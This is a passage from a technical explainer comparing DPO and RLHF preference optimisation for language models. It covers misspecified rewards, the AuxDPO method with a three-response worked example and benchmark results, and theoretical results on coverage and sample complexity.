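When the policy cannot express the true reward, DPO has to compromise, and Gopalan and colleagues show that the compromise depends on the make-up of the dataset. Statisticians call such a method a misspecified estimator, because no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. With unlimited labels, DPO chooses the implicit reward that minimises

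Σ (number of comparisons of the pair) · KL(true preference ‖ predicted preference),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses and each KL term compares two probabilities that one response wins.

In the earlier example, A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter that makes A more likely only by making B less likely. The table gives DPO's solution at β = 1 for several mixtures of comparisons. RLHF's solution assumes that the data is enough to learn all three rewards.

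| Comparisons | Probability of B, the best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all A against C | 9% | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 48% | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all A against B | 51% | 2.20 |
| DPO, nearly all B against C | 87% | 2.75 |
| RLHF, any mixture | 67% | 2.42 |

If more than about 65% of comparisons are between A and C, and the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction. When nearly all comparisons are between B and C, DPO gets a higher reward than RLHF but moves too far from the reference model, given the KL penalty.

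The reference model in this example gives every response a probability of one third, so coverage is excellent. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not enough for DPO to succeed. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' theorem, which also assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's responses, a condition that a policy with one parameter cannot meet.

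Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. The offsets absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, and developers discard them after training. To stop them from absorbing what the policy should learn, AuxDPO requires

Σ (offset) · (gradient of log π_ref) = 0,

where the sum runs over the responses in the dataset and the gradient shows how a small change in the policy's parameters would affect each response's probability. Under a strong KL penalty, adding a reward that satisfies this condition does not change the policy that RLHF would choose.

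In the three-response example, the condition forces A and B to have the same offset and leaves C's free. The policy and offsets can then fit all three preferences exactly, so the mixture of comparisons no longer matters. B's probability is 51% at β = 1, which is in the right direction but below RLHF's 67%. The two methods agree only when β is large.

The theory fits large models less well. The condition has one equation per parameter, and a language model usually has far more parameters than there are offsets. In general, only offsets of zero would then satisfy the condition, and AuxDPO would reduce to DPO. For large models, AuxDPO therefore penalises violations within each batch and keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero.

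AuxDPO still performed well in experiments. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Training on UltraFeedback, which does not target these questions, raised this to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When training used questions from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO's larger lead over DPO after training on UltraFeedback is encouraging, but the experiments included no RLHF policy, so they do not show whether AuxDPO reaches the solution it was designed to imitate.

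### Which assumptions hold for language models

Song et al. and Huang et al. both assume in their guarantees that the reference model generated the compared responses. This is roughly true when developers collect comparisons of their own fine-tuned model's outputs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but false for public datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many other models.

The results that favour RLHF also assume that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that real PPO runs fall well short of this. Limiting the KL divergence doesn't ensure good coverage either. A policy with a divergence below 1 can still write a response 10% of the time that the reference model would write about once in 220,000 attempts. RLHF's guarantee is very weak in that case, which is consistent with the overoptimisation Gao and colleagues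 measured.

It is less clear how often a policy is too limited to express the reward. Gopalan and colleagues' example has one parameter, while real policies can have billions. Such limits are more plausible when developers train only a few layers or a small add-on network. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in that setting, although it also did better when all the parameters were trainable. Shi and colleagues add that too little data can have much the same effect as too little capacity.

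DPO has the theoretical advantage when the reward model is the weaker network. This could happen because developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy, as OpenAI did for the largest InstructGPT. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards and policies built from fixed lists of features. If the reward's features cannot express the true reward, RLHF has a constant extra error no matter how many comparisons it uses. DPO's extra error is multiplied by β, so a developer can try to reduce it by lowering β.

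Lowering β does not always help. Nika and colleagues show that DPO's error from limited data is proportional to 1/β, so a smaller β increases it. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, where most comparisons are between A and C, DPO with a very small β always outputs A and gets a reward of 2, although a reward of 3 was available.

Nika and colleagues find that if the true reward is expressible and β is suitable, the error from limited data is about √(d/n) for both RLHF and DPO. Here n is the number of comparisons, and d is the number of reward features for RLHF and policy features for DPO. With a million comparisons, 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, the error is about 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO. RLHF has no such advantage when the numbers of features are equal.

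In the original DPO paper's film-review experiment, DPO outperformed PPO. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a weak reward model, but DPO also outperformed a version of PPO trained on the true reward.
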